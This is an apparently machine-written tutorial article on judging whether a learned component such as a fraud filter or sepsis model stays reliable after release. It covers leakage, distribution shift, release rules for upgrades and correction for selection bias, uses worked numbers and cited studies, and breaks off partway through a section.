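# Testing whether a learned component that looked stable in training will stay stable in use

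## Why a component can look stable in training and fail in use

A learned component is part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include spam filters, demand forecasters, control policies for robots and trading rules tuned on past prices. Some are very small. A probe, for example, is a classifier that reads a large language model's internal activations to flag inputs such as dangerous requests. Before release, somebody has to decide whether the component will keep working on real cases. The usual evidence is its score on data it did not learn from.

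That score can go out of date quickly. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier for questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, began at about 0.76. The questions changed over the next 52 weeks but the classifier was not retrained, and its ROC-AUC fell below 0.45, worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

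For the person approving a release, a component is stable if its measured behaviour stays within a stated tolerance as the data, conditions or date change. Researchers also use the word for several narrower properties, and a component can have one without the others.

### Four meanings of "stable"

Suppose that a payments firm has built a filter to block fraudulent payments, and an engineer there calls the filter stable. She could mean any of the following:

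- Algorithmic stability: the fitted filter changes little when one training example changes.
- Stability across environments: the filter performs about equally well in every country, or for every type of card.
- Stability over time: the filter performs as well next year as it does now.
- Robustness to small input changes: the filter gives nearly the same output for a payment of 40.00 and an otherwise identical payment of 40.10.

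Algorithmic stability has the tidiest theory, so it is tempting to lean on it. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook on machine learning, define its average form as follows. Take a training sample S of n examples and let A(S) be the model that the algorithm A fits to it. Swap the i-th example for a new one, Z′ᵢ, drawn from the same population, and call the altered sample S⁽ⁱ⁾. Then

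$$\Delta(A)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathrm{loss}(A(S),Z'_i)-\mathrm{loss}(A(S^{(i)}),Z'_i)\Big)\right]$$

The first model was not trained on Z′ᵢ and the second was, so the formula compares the loss on new examples with the loss on training examples. Hardt and Recht prove that the formula equals the expected generalization gap, the average amount by which performance on new cases falls short of performance on the training set. For some methods, they also bound the worst case. If the loss function is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with curvature of at least μ) and its slope never exceeds L, changing one training example changes the loss on any case by at most 4L²/(μn), which shrinks as the training set grows.

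This result is strong, but it covers only the case where every example, old or new, comes from the same population. A filter trained on fifty million payments may barely change when any one of them is removed from the training data, and still fail in a country that none of them came from.

A filter that performs equally well across environments today can still fail next year, because fraud can change everywhere at once. A steady overall score also doesn't show that a filter works equally well everywhere, since the score can hold for years while the filter gets better in one country and worse in another. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the hypothetical case of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically, but the change within some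 group of patients could still be large enough to harm them.

Robustness to small input changes is easily mistaken for general reliability. A filter can give the same wrong answer for inputs of 40.00 and 40.10. Training for robustness can also damage algorithmic stability. Adversarial training fits the model to the worst version of each example within a small distance ε. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the known bounds on the effect of changing one training example. With ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. With adversarial training, the bound has an extra term proportional to ε that more data does not remove. An upper bound doesn't prove that the damage happens, but this one fits experiments on standard image sets,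 where accuracy on perturbed test images starts to fall partway through training while accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising. Adversarial training probably doesn't have to damage stability, because the paper also gives a modified algorithm whose bound lacks the extra term.

A model that is robust to one kind of change may still be vulnerable to another. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which models that coped well with a changed mix of subgroups remained vulnerable to corrupted inputs.

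A fraud filter that blocks nothing is stable on all four counts, because it catches 0% of frauds in every country and every year, whatever its training data and however its input varies. Stability is worth having only at an acceptable level of performance, so a useful claim about a component needs to state a minimum performance as well as how much that performance may vary.

### What a held-out score estimates

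As a basic precaution, machine learning engineers split their labelled data into development data and a test set, also called the holdout. They fit models to one part of the development data, the training data, and use the rest to tune settings and compare versions. They use the test set only to judge the finished model. A model can memorise its training data, so its score there may reveal little about how it will perform on new cases. The test score avoids this problem because the model cannot memorise cases that had no influence on it.

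For a single model chosen without any look at the test set, the test score is an unbiased estimate of performance on the population that the test cases came from. Its precision depends on the number of cases. Hardt and Recht derive from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, that with probability 1 − δ the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

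With 2,500 cases and δ at 5%, the bound is 2.4 percentage points, which is conservative. If the true success rate is 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,500), or 0.8 points, and about 95% of test scores will fall within 1.6 points of the true rate.

All of this concerns new data drawn from the same source. Hardt and Recht write that generalization in this sense means doing well on more of the same data and "decidedly *not*" on data from elsewhere. Even small differences in the data seem to lower performance. Hardt and Recht describe how researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image-recognition benchmarks, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model scored substantially lower on the new images.

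The period the data comes from is part of its source as well. If a firm shuffles two years of payments and sets aside a random tenth for testing, the test set covers the same two years as the training data, and a filter can score well on it by relying on habits that will be gone in six months. *Drift Happens* (2026) compares several kinds of neural network on dated data from three domains, training them on past data and testing them on periods before and after it. The features that raised accuracy most within the training period were the first to degrade afterwards. If that holds generally, choosing the model with the best same-period score may tend to favour features that will not last.

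### Where the gap comes from

Four things can separate the performance that a team reports from the performance that users get.

A test set is finite, so any score on it includes some sampling error, which for a single model is about as likely to lower the score as to raise it. When a team scores many candidates and keeps the best, it tends to choose one whose score was raised by chance. This selection bias makes the winner's score overstate its true performance, by an amount that grows with the number of candidates.

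Leakage occurs when a model is tested with information it will not have in use. The same customer may appear in both the training data and the test set. A feature may also contain the answer. For example, if an analyst counts the complaints against a card months after a transaction, the count will include the complaint that exposed the fraud. This mistake is easy to make with fraud data because the labels arrive late. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda from the travel site Booking.com, puts the delay at minutes to days for internal investigations and days to weeks for outside notifications of fraud.

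Distribution shift is a difference between the data in the test and the data in use. Write X for the features of a case and Y for its label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, sorts shifts by the part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) that moves:

- Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same, as when the firm enters a country where people make smaller payments but a payment of any given kind is as likely to be fraudulent as before.
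- Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when fraud becomes twice as common but looks the way it always did.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same, as when a familiar kind of payment turns from mostly honest to mostly fraudulent.

Tax and colleagues call label shift "prior shift", and Singh and colleagues call a change in P(Y|X) "outcome shift". The kind of shift matters because different shifts affect different measures. Pure label shift does not change the share of frauds that a fixed filter catches, because the frauds themselves have not changed, but it does change the share of blocked payments that are honest. Concept drift is perhaps the hardest to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what the model was trained to learn.

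Some shifts are to settings with few examples in the developers' data. Long inputs and conversations of many turns are hard for language models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes on those models struggle there too. An ordinary test set may not reveal these problems, because models that score equally well on it can still perform differently in use. D'Amour and Heller (2021) found this for medical images from a new type of camera in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*.

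The remaining source is a change in the behavior of people, or of the component itself, caused by the release or the test. Tax and colleagues separate natural drift, such as changes caused by holiday shopping or a redesigned checkout page, from adversarial drift, in which a fraudster whose attempts fail keeps modifying the attack until one succeeds. Adversarial drift happens because the fraud filter blocks attempts, while natural drift would have happened anyway.

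### The fraud filter in numbers

This example uses an invented payments firm and invented figures. The firm's present filter, the incumbent, catches 80% of frauds. A learned filter would be cheaper to run, so the firm would accept one that catches slightly less fraud, but not less than 75%. Its engineers build 100 candidates and score them all on a test set with 2,500 frauds. All the candidates block the same share of honest payments, so none can catch more fraud just by blocking more honest customers. The winner catches 82.0% of the frauds, so it looks both cheaper and better than the incumbent.

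| Data | Frauds caught | Points lost | Cause | Step that measures the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set on which the winner was picked | 82.0% | | | |
| Fresh data from the same period | 80.0% | 2 | Selection | Correction for selection |
| Later data, before fraudsters adapt | 77.0% | 3 | Drift | Test on later data |
| Live use, after fraudsters adapt | 68.0% | 9 | Response | Test for response |

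Of every 2,500 frauds, the firm expected to miss 450 and ends up missing 800. The floor allows 625.

The arithmetic is a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate score appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus:

82.0 − 68.0 = (82.0 − 80.0) + (80.0 − 77.0) + (77.0 − 68.0) = 2 + 3 + 9 = 14

Statisticians use the same device to take drift itself apart. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) works through a model that predicts employment and does worse when its users move it to Maryland, where they have enough labelled data to evaluate a model and too little to train one. Singh and colleagues give a two-term version. Let Z₀(x) be the model's average loss on cases with features x before the shift and Z₁(x) the same after it, and let E₀ and E₁ average over the old and the new mix of cases. The rise in average loss is then

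$$\big(E_1[Z_0]-E_0[Z_0]\big)+E_1[Z_1-Z_0]$$

The first term keeps the old error rates and changes only the mix of cases, so it measures the effect of covariate shift alone. The second keeps the new mix and changes the error rates. The two need different repairs, because more data on the newly common cases might fix the first, while the second means that the old labels are now misleading.

The firm's split is cleaner than a real one would be because it leaves out leakage and any sampling error in the last three scores. If each score came from its own sample of 2,500 frauds, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a 2-point loss would be hard to tell from noise. The order of the steps also affects the split, since the 9 points are the additional loss from adaptation after drift has already happened.

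Drift and response are also hard to separate in live data because they happen in the same months. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors over four successive time windows, and their F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by 24% to 30%. Retraining helped but did not stop the decline. The relative fall was far steeper than the invented firm's 3 points of drift, but the fraud rate also fell over the same period, which by itself tends to lower F1. We cannot tell from the figures how much of the rest came from fraudsters reacting to being caught. The 9 points are not based on any real-world estimate. Tax and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was still little insight into how fraudsters respond and adapt.

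The firm can separate the two drops because of when it collects its data. The later payments date from months when the incumbent filter was still in use, so the fraudsters had adapted to that filter and had never encountered the new one. A test on those payments can reveal the 3-point drop but not the 9-point drop. At 77.0%, the winner is still above the 75% floor, so a firm that stopped testing there would release it.

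## Stating the claim and setting data aside

Whether 77.0% is good enough depends on what the firm claimed and how many frauds it counted. If the firm claims only that the new filter "works", no result can refute the claim, because after a bad month somebody can always point to a better month or a more favorable metric. So the firm should write the claim down before anyone scores the filter on the test set. The claim needs seven parts: a population, a period, a metric, slices (subgroups that the firm judges separately), a tolerance, an incumbent and a permitted error rate.

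### The fraud filter's claim

Suppose the invented firm operates in four regions. Its claim could read:

> On card payments in the firm's four regions from January to March, the new filter catches at least 75% of frauds overall and at least 70% in each region. These are percentages of the number of frauds, measured at the cut-off score the engineers fixed during development. The current filter catches 80% and stays in use unless the test shows that the new one meets every minimum. The procedure has at most a 5% chance of releasing a filter that falls below any of these minimums.

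The population and period determine which payments count. If the engineers want to exclude awkward cases, such as payments with missing data, they have to list them here, because dropping hard cases later would raise the score. The metric needs a fixed cut-off, so that the filter cannot score higher by blocking more honest customers. It also needs a unit, because a filter that catches 75% of frauds by number may catch much less than 75% of the stolen money.

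Scoring each region as its own slice keeps three good regions from hiding a bad one. The firm sets a lower floor for each region than for the total because it can absorb a poor result in one region more easily than in all of them. This is the right kind of reason because it comes from the business. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) advises setting tolerances by what they mean in the application. Widening a tolerance because the team's favourite candidate has noisy scores would fit the claim to the candidate instead.

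The incumbent is both the standard of comparison and the fallback. But tolerances can add up over several releases. A firm that lets each new filter be 5 points worse than the one before could drop from 80% to 65% in three releases without breaking its own rule. Comparing every release with one fixed reference prevents this.

The permitted error rate limits how often the procedure releases a filter that breaks the claim. It is not the probability that a released filter is bad. At a permitted rate of 5%, if a team only ever tests bad filters, at most 5% of them will pass, but every filter it releases will be bad.

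### Choosing the unit to hold out

The test set should be new to the component in the same way that real cases will be. In *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial with mostly medical examples, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) advise first deciding what will be unfamiliar when the model is in use, then holding out whole units of that kind.

| What will be new in use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
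| Another case from a known source | Single cases |
| A new customer or patient | Every case from some customers or patients |
| A new device | Every case from some devices |
| A new hospital or country | Every case from some hospitals or countries |

A random split holds out single cases, so it suits only the top row. If a patient has twenty recordings, a random split will probably put some in the training data and some in the test set, and the model can then score well by recognising the patient. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* reported a correlation of 0.59 to 0.63 between estimated and true blood pressure when the data were split by recording, but only 0.29 to 0.37 when each person's recordings were kept on one side of the split. The higher figures greatly overstate how well the model would work on new patients.

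The mistake persists even where it is easy to avoid. *MalariaNet* describes a public collection of 27,558 blood cell images from about 200 patient slides. Every file name includes the slide's identifier, yet researchers usually split the collection by cell.

If a split puts the same patients in the training and test sets, repeating it many times makes the average steadier, but the average still measures performance on familiar patients. Extra recordings from the same people don't make the sample of people larger either. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 subjects, which count as 30 independent units if the claim is about new subjects. If the claim is about new hospitals, 600 examinations from three hospitals count as three units, which is too few for a precise estimate.

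The fraud filter will check payments from both regular and new customers. If the firm held out all payments from some customers, it would measure how well the filter works on new customers, but it might underestimate how well it works on regular customers, whose habits are in the training data. A test on later payments fits the firm's claim better because it includes both groups in their natural proportions. That test would not support a claim about a fifth region, because the engineers would need to leave one of the four regions out of training and test on it.

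### Leaks through copies and preprocessing

Even a sensible choice of unit fails if the training data contains copies of test cases. File names don't reliably reveal these copies, because public collections often contain the same recording under several names. A more reliable method is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the data itself, for every case and look for matches. *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* recommends doing this before splitting by patient. Without the search for duplicates, several of the study's models reached 100% accuracy.

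Hashing finds exact copies but not two different recordings of one person. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a well-known archive of time series, therefore also checks for shared subjects, devices and recording sessions, and marks each split as leaking, clean or unknown. The "unknown" label is worth copying, since a team with no record of where its cases came from can't know whether its split is clean.

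Preprocessing can also leak information from the test data. Engineers often rescale the features, fill in missing values or pick the most useful columns before they fit a model. If they do this on all the data before splitting it, the test cases influence the model. The safe order is to split first, then fit every step on the training data alone.

How much harm this does depends mostly on whether the step uses the labels. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran leaky and clean versions of the same analysis on eight datasets, with three kinds of model, and compared the ROC-AUC in percentage points:

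| Leak | Average inflation, points |
|---|---|
| Averaging the labels in each category, test cases included | 2.42 |
| Choosing features with all the labels | 1.93 |
| Copying 20% of test cases into the training data | 1.52 |
| Rescaling on all the data | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.11 |

The top row concerns target encoding, which replaces a category with its average label. A fraud filter, for example, could replace each merchant's name with the share of its payments that were fraudulent. If a merchant has only two payments and one is in the test set, that payment's own label makes up half of the average. Sharma tested this with a category unrelated to the labels and found inflation of 5.87 points with about two cases per category and 0.61 with fifty. This is a concern for a payments firm with many small merchants.

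Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, reached a similar ranking on 2,047 datasets. Rescaling on all the data changed the ROC-AUC by less than 0.1 points on average. Roth found that choosing features this way was harmless on typical datasets but inflated the score by 1.8 points when there were many features relative to cases. This may explain why Sharma's result on choosing features seems to differ, since Sharma added at least 150 columns of pure noise to each dataset. With enough useless columns, some will match the test labels by luck.

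Flexible models gain more from copied cases because they can memorise them. In Sharma's experiment, copying added 2.55 points for random forests and 0.65 for logistic regression. All of these averages come from tabular datasets split at random, so they give little idea of what happens when cases share a patient or a hospital. Roth points out that random splitting hides such leaks, because the supposedly clean score includes their effect too.

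Frauds are rare, so engineers often balance fraud data with SMOTE, which makes artificial frauds by blending similar real ones. If they balance before splitting the data, test data can leak into training, because an artificial fraud in the training set may be a blend of real frauds in the test set. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) calls balancing before the split the most common bad practice in the literature on card fraud. The firm's engineers should split first and balance only the training data.

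### A sepsis model at outside hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how far a developer's figures can be from what users get. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported a ROC-AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three outside studies with 922,754 patients and found a ROC-AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Results at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

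A leak may explain part of the gap. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, say this may have contributed to the poor results, along with the choice of outcome labels and limited generalizability. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

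Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, using scores the model produced in live use. The ROC-AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the model did about as well as its developer had said. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. However, every site had first tuned the new model on its own past patients, so the study supports a claim about new patients at a hospital that has supplied training data, but not about a hospital that installs the model untuned.

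The details also show why a claim needs its parts in writing:

- Population: the study followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count was missing. This excluded 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.
- Metric: at the University of Michigan, the model caught 60% of sepsis cases if an alert at any time before onset counted. When the researchers judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the figure was 25% at the same cut-off.
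- Cut-off: to catch 60% of cases, one site needed a cut-off of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many patients or flood its staff with alerts.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* makes the same distinction between evaluating a model by patient and evaluating it by individual score. Two honest teams could report very different figures for the same model because one counted patients and the other counted scores.

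### Three rules for releasing an upgrade

With a clean test set, the firm still needs a rule for turning a score into a decision. Zhang and colleagues compare three. Let D be the true change in performance from the incumbent to the candidate, D̂ the change measured on the test set, σ the standard error of that measurement, and ε the tolerance. For a 5% error rate, z is 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. The rules release the candidate if

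$$\text{Point estimate:}\quad \hat D\ge-\varepsilon$$

$$\text{No harm detected:}\quad \hat D+z\sigma\ge-\varepsilon$$

$$\text{Non-inferiority shown:}\quad \hat D-z\sigma\ge-\varepsilon$$

The point-estimate rule ignores sampling error. The no-harm rule adds a margin for error in the candidate's favour, so it blocks a release only when there is strong evidence of harm. The non-inferiority rule subtracts the same margin, so it allows a release only when there is strong evidence that the candidate is good enough. A team that releases a model because it found "no statistically significant regression" is using the no-harm rule, and may not realise how weak a guarantee that rule gives.

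Zhang and colleagues work through the example of a clearly harmful candidate with a true change of −0.20, a tolerance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. Under the no-harm rule, it passes if its measured change is at least −0.05 − 0.164, or about −0.214. The true change is above that threshold, so the candidate passes more often than not. Under the non-inferiority rule, the measured change must be at least −0.05 + 0.164, or about +0.114, which is more than three standard errors above the true change.

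| Rule | Measured change needed | Chance of releasing the harmful candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | −0.050 | 0.067 |
| No harm detected | −0.214 | 0.558 |
| Non-inferiority shown | +0.114 | 0.00083 |

Suppose the team uses a quarter as many test cases, which doubles the standard error to 0.20. The chance of release rises to about 0.81 under the no-harm rule but stays below 0.01 under the non-inferiority rule. Under the no-harm rule, then, testing less makes a team more likely to release a harmful candidate, which is a bad property in a safety check. The point-estimate rule does fairly well here only because the harm is so large. It would release a candidate just beyond the tolerance about half the time.

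### Requiring every slice to pass

The no-harm rule gets worse as the number of slices grows. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate with 32 slices and 512 test cases in each. One slice had a true change of −0.022, slightly beyond the tolerance of 0.02, and the others had all improved by 0.08. Over 20,000 trials, the no-harm rule released this candidate 99.7% of the time and the point-estimate rule 40.9%. An exact non-inferiority test released it 2.6% of the time, within the 5% target.

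With a single slice, the no-harm rule released the harmful candidate in 92.7% of trials. The rate rises with more slices because the team has to guard against more false alarms. With 32 slices, it divides its 5% false-alarm allowance by 32, so each alarm needs stronger evidence, including the one for the slice that really is worse. These rates overstate how often the rule would miss a serious regression, since the simulated slice was only 0.002 beyond the tolerance. But unlike the exact test, the rule sets no limit on how often it releases a harmful candidate.

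The non-inferiority rule needs no such division, because the firm can release the candidate only if every region passes. Suppose the candidate truly fails in one slice, say the third region. The firm could then release it only if that region passed by mistake. The chance of that is at most 5%, and requiring more regions to pass can't raise it, even if results in different regions are correlated. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. A firm that could release after a pass in any one region would need the division, because each region would be another chance to pass by luck. Trying several candidates on the same test set creates the same problem, as the same paper shows in a separate experiment.

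Each further slice makes it harder for a good candidate to pass. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a safe candidate that had improved by 0.01 in every slice. With 512 cases per slice, it passed the exact test 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. Dividing the error rate by the number of slices would have lowered the pass rate to 16% with eight slices and zero with 32. With 2,048 cases per slice and an undivided error rate, the candidate passed almost every time. A firm should therefore choose slices whose results it would act on, rather than every subgroup it can name.

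### Does 77.0% clear the floor?

The firm's measured catch rate is 77.0% on 2,500 later frauds, which is 1,925 caught. It had fixed the candidate before scoring it on these payments, so the plain test applies. The one-sided 95% lower bound is

$$0.770-1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.77\times0.23}{2500}}\approx0.756$$

That is above 75%, so the filter passes overall. Suppose each region supplied 625 of the frauds, and the filter caught 494, 488, 481 and 462 in the four regions. The weakest region has a catch rate of 73.9% and a lower bound of 71.0%, above its floor of 70%. The filter meets every floor, so as far as this test goes, the firm can release it. If the firm had demanded 75% in every region, the filter would have failed, because two of the regional lower bounds are below 75%.

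The filter passes so narrowly that the result depends on the choice of test. The more cautious Hoeffding bound gives a lower limit of 74.6%, which would block the release. An exact binomial test agrees with the calculation above: a filter with a true rate of 75% would catch 1,925 or more frauds only about 1% of the time. The exact test is the better choice for a count of hits and misses, but the engineers need to name it in advance. Otherwise they could try several tests and report only one that the filter passed.

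The calculation also assumes that the frauds are independent. Suppose instead that they came from 500 attacks of five payments each, and that a filter which catches one payment in an attack tends to catch the others. If cases come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the variance of the average grows by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.4, the factor is 2.6, so the 2,500 frauds carry about as much information as 960 independent ones. The lower bound falls to 74.8% and the filter fails. Grouped cases can therefore change the result even when none of them leaks into the training data. *PathoSafe*, on detecting pathogens in microscope images, reports both effects. Cells from the same slide inflated the accuracy under a random split and broke the independence assumption behind the statistical guarantee.

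In cross-validation, engineers rotate which part of the data they hold out. The models in different rounds share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent. Roth checked the usual 95% confidence intervals from five rounds against a separate held-out sample. The intervals contained the held-out result only about 55% of the time, which makes them a poor basis for a release decision.

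Scoring both filters on the same frauds makes the comparison more precise, because some frauds are hard for any filter and that difficulty cancels out. Suppose the incumbent still catches 80% of these frauds and the new filter 77%, and the two disagree on 15% of them. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 if each filter had its own sample of 2,500. The lower bound on the change is −4.3 points with shared frauds and −4.9 with separate ones. Comparing the new filter with the incumbent also protects the firm if fraud becomes harder for every filter to catch, because a fixed floor of 75% might then reject a new filter that is better than the incumbent.

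### How many cases the test needs

The firm can work out before the test how many frauds it needs. Let p be the catch rate that it expects, and γ the margin between p and the floor. If it wants a good filter to pass with probability 1 − β, it needs roughly

$$n\ge p(1-p)\left(\frac{z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta}}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

where z_α is 1.645 for a 5% error rate and z_β is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing. The margin matters most, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases.

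| True catch rate | Margin above 75% | Frauds needed for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 points | about 400 |
| 77% | 2 points | about 2,700 |
| 76% | 1 point | about 11,300 |

With 2,500 frauds, a filter whose true rate is 77% would fail the test about one time in four. The firm might accept that risk, since a failure only means keeping a filter that already works. To give the filter a 90% chance of passing, the firm would have to wait for about 3,800 frauds.

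Zhang and colleagues give a more cautious formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which covers K slices at once:

$$n\ge\frac12\left[\frac{W}{\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{K}{\beta}}+\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}}\,\right)\right]^2$$

Here n is the number of cases a slice needs, γ is the margin in that slice, and W is the width of the range in which a single case's score can fall. For the fraud filter overall, with a width of 1 and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives about 11,200 frauds, roughly four times as many as the normal approximation. Going from one slice to 32 raises the number of cases needed per slice by about three quarters. If the slices don't overlap, the total is more than fifty times as large.

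Requirements like these can make a test impossible to pass. Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on small neural networks that read handwritten digits, treating each of the ten digits as a slice and setting a tolerance of 3 points. They had only 35 to 37 test cases per digit, so a candidate would have had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit. That was impossible because the incumbent was already about 95% accurate overall. The procedure kept the incumbent in all ten runs, even in the five where further training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would need about 6,658 cases per digit just to bring the margin for error below the tolerance.

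The proofs and simulations show that this procedure rarely releases a harmful model if its assumptions hold, but in its only runs on real data it never released an upgrade. Less conservative tests, fewer slices or a wider tolerance would make it easier for an upgrade to pass, provided the team chooses them beforehand. Zhang and colleagues end the attempt after a failure. The engineers can repair the candidate, but they need fresh data to test it again unless they planned for repeated tests from the start.

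## Correcting for having picked the best of many candidates

The earlier score of 82.0% was the highest of 100 scores on one test set, so it needs correcting for selection bias. The firm could test its filter on later payments without this correction because the engineers had already chosen the filter.

In *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, White (2000) compares the problem to a newsletter scam. A swindler tells half of a large group that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. He then writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and splits them again. If he starts with 10,240 people, after ten weeks ten of them will have seen ten correct predictions in a row. An engineer who sees only the winning filter's score is in much the same position as those ten people.

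### How fast the inflation grows

Let candidate k have a true catch rate μₖ and a measured rate μₖ + εₖ, where the error εₖ is normal with mean zero and standard error σ. Suppose first that all K candidates are equally good. The winner is then simply the one with the largest error, and its score is too high by E[max εₖ] on average. For any t > 0,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_k \varepsilon_k]}\le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_k \varepsilon_k}\big]\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\varepsilon_k}\big]=K e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

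The left-hand inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards. The next one holds because the largest of K positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_k \varepsilon_k]\le\frac{\ln K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K). This bound needs no assumption about how the candidates relate to one another. If they are independent, the true average approaches the bound as K grows, but slowly. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, uses a closer approximation for the independent case:

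$$\mathbb{E}[\max_k \varepsilon_k]\approx\sigma\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac1K\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac1{Ke}\right)\right]$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and γ is about 0.577. The firm's standard error is 0.8 points, which gives the following inflation.

| Independent, equally good candidates | Bound, in standard errors | Actual average, in standard errors | Inflation, points |
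|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 3.1 |

This explains the firm's 2 points of selection loss. All 100 filters truly catch 80%, but the best scores 82%. The first ten candidates add 1.2 points to the loss, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.5.

Real candidates usually differ in quality, which reduces the inflation. If their true rates are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, the scores have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), and on average a fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate is due to luck. With τ also at 0.8 points, the winner of 100 candidates has a score that overstates its true rate by 1.4 points on average, but that true rate is still 1.4 points better than the average candidate's. It therefore still makes sense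 to pick the top scorer, but not to use its score as an estimate of its true rate.

*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) shows the same growth in simulated trading. The simulation generated 2,520 days of random returns that no strategy could predict. It scored K strategies on one part of the data, kept the best and scored it again on a separate, later part. The score is the absolute value of the average return divided by its standard error. A strategy with no skill scores about 0.80 on average.

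| Strategies tried | Winner's score on the selection data | Same strategy on later data | Winners that look significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

The later score stays at the no-skill level however long the search was. Nikolopoulos also reports the ratio of the two scores, but gives it as 5.12 at 1,000 strategies in the text and 3.33 in the results table. The gap between the scores, 2.68 standard errors, is therefore safer to quote.

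### Testing the winner against 80%

A score of 82.0% is 2.5 standard errors above 80%. A single filter with a true rate of 80% would score that high only 0.6% of the time, but with 100 independent filters at 80%, the chance that at least one scores 82% or more is 1 − (1 − 0.0062)¹⁰⁰, or about 46%. An engineer who forgot about the other 99 would use the 0.6% figure and conclude that the winner beats the incumbent.

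The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and a 5% limit, each test uses a level of 0.05%. A candidate then needs to reach 82.6%, which is 3.29 standard errors above 80%, and the winner does not reach it. The correction works however the test results are correlated, because the chance that at least one bad candidate passes can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is at most 100 × 0.05% = 5%.

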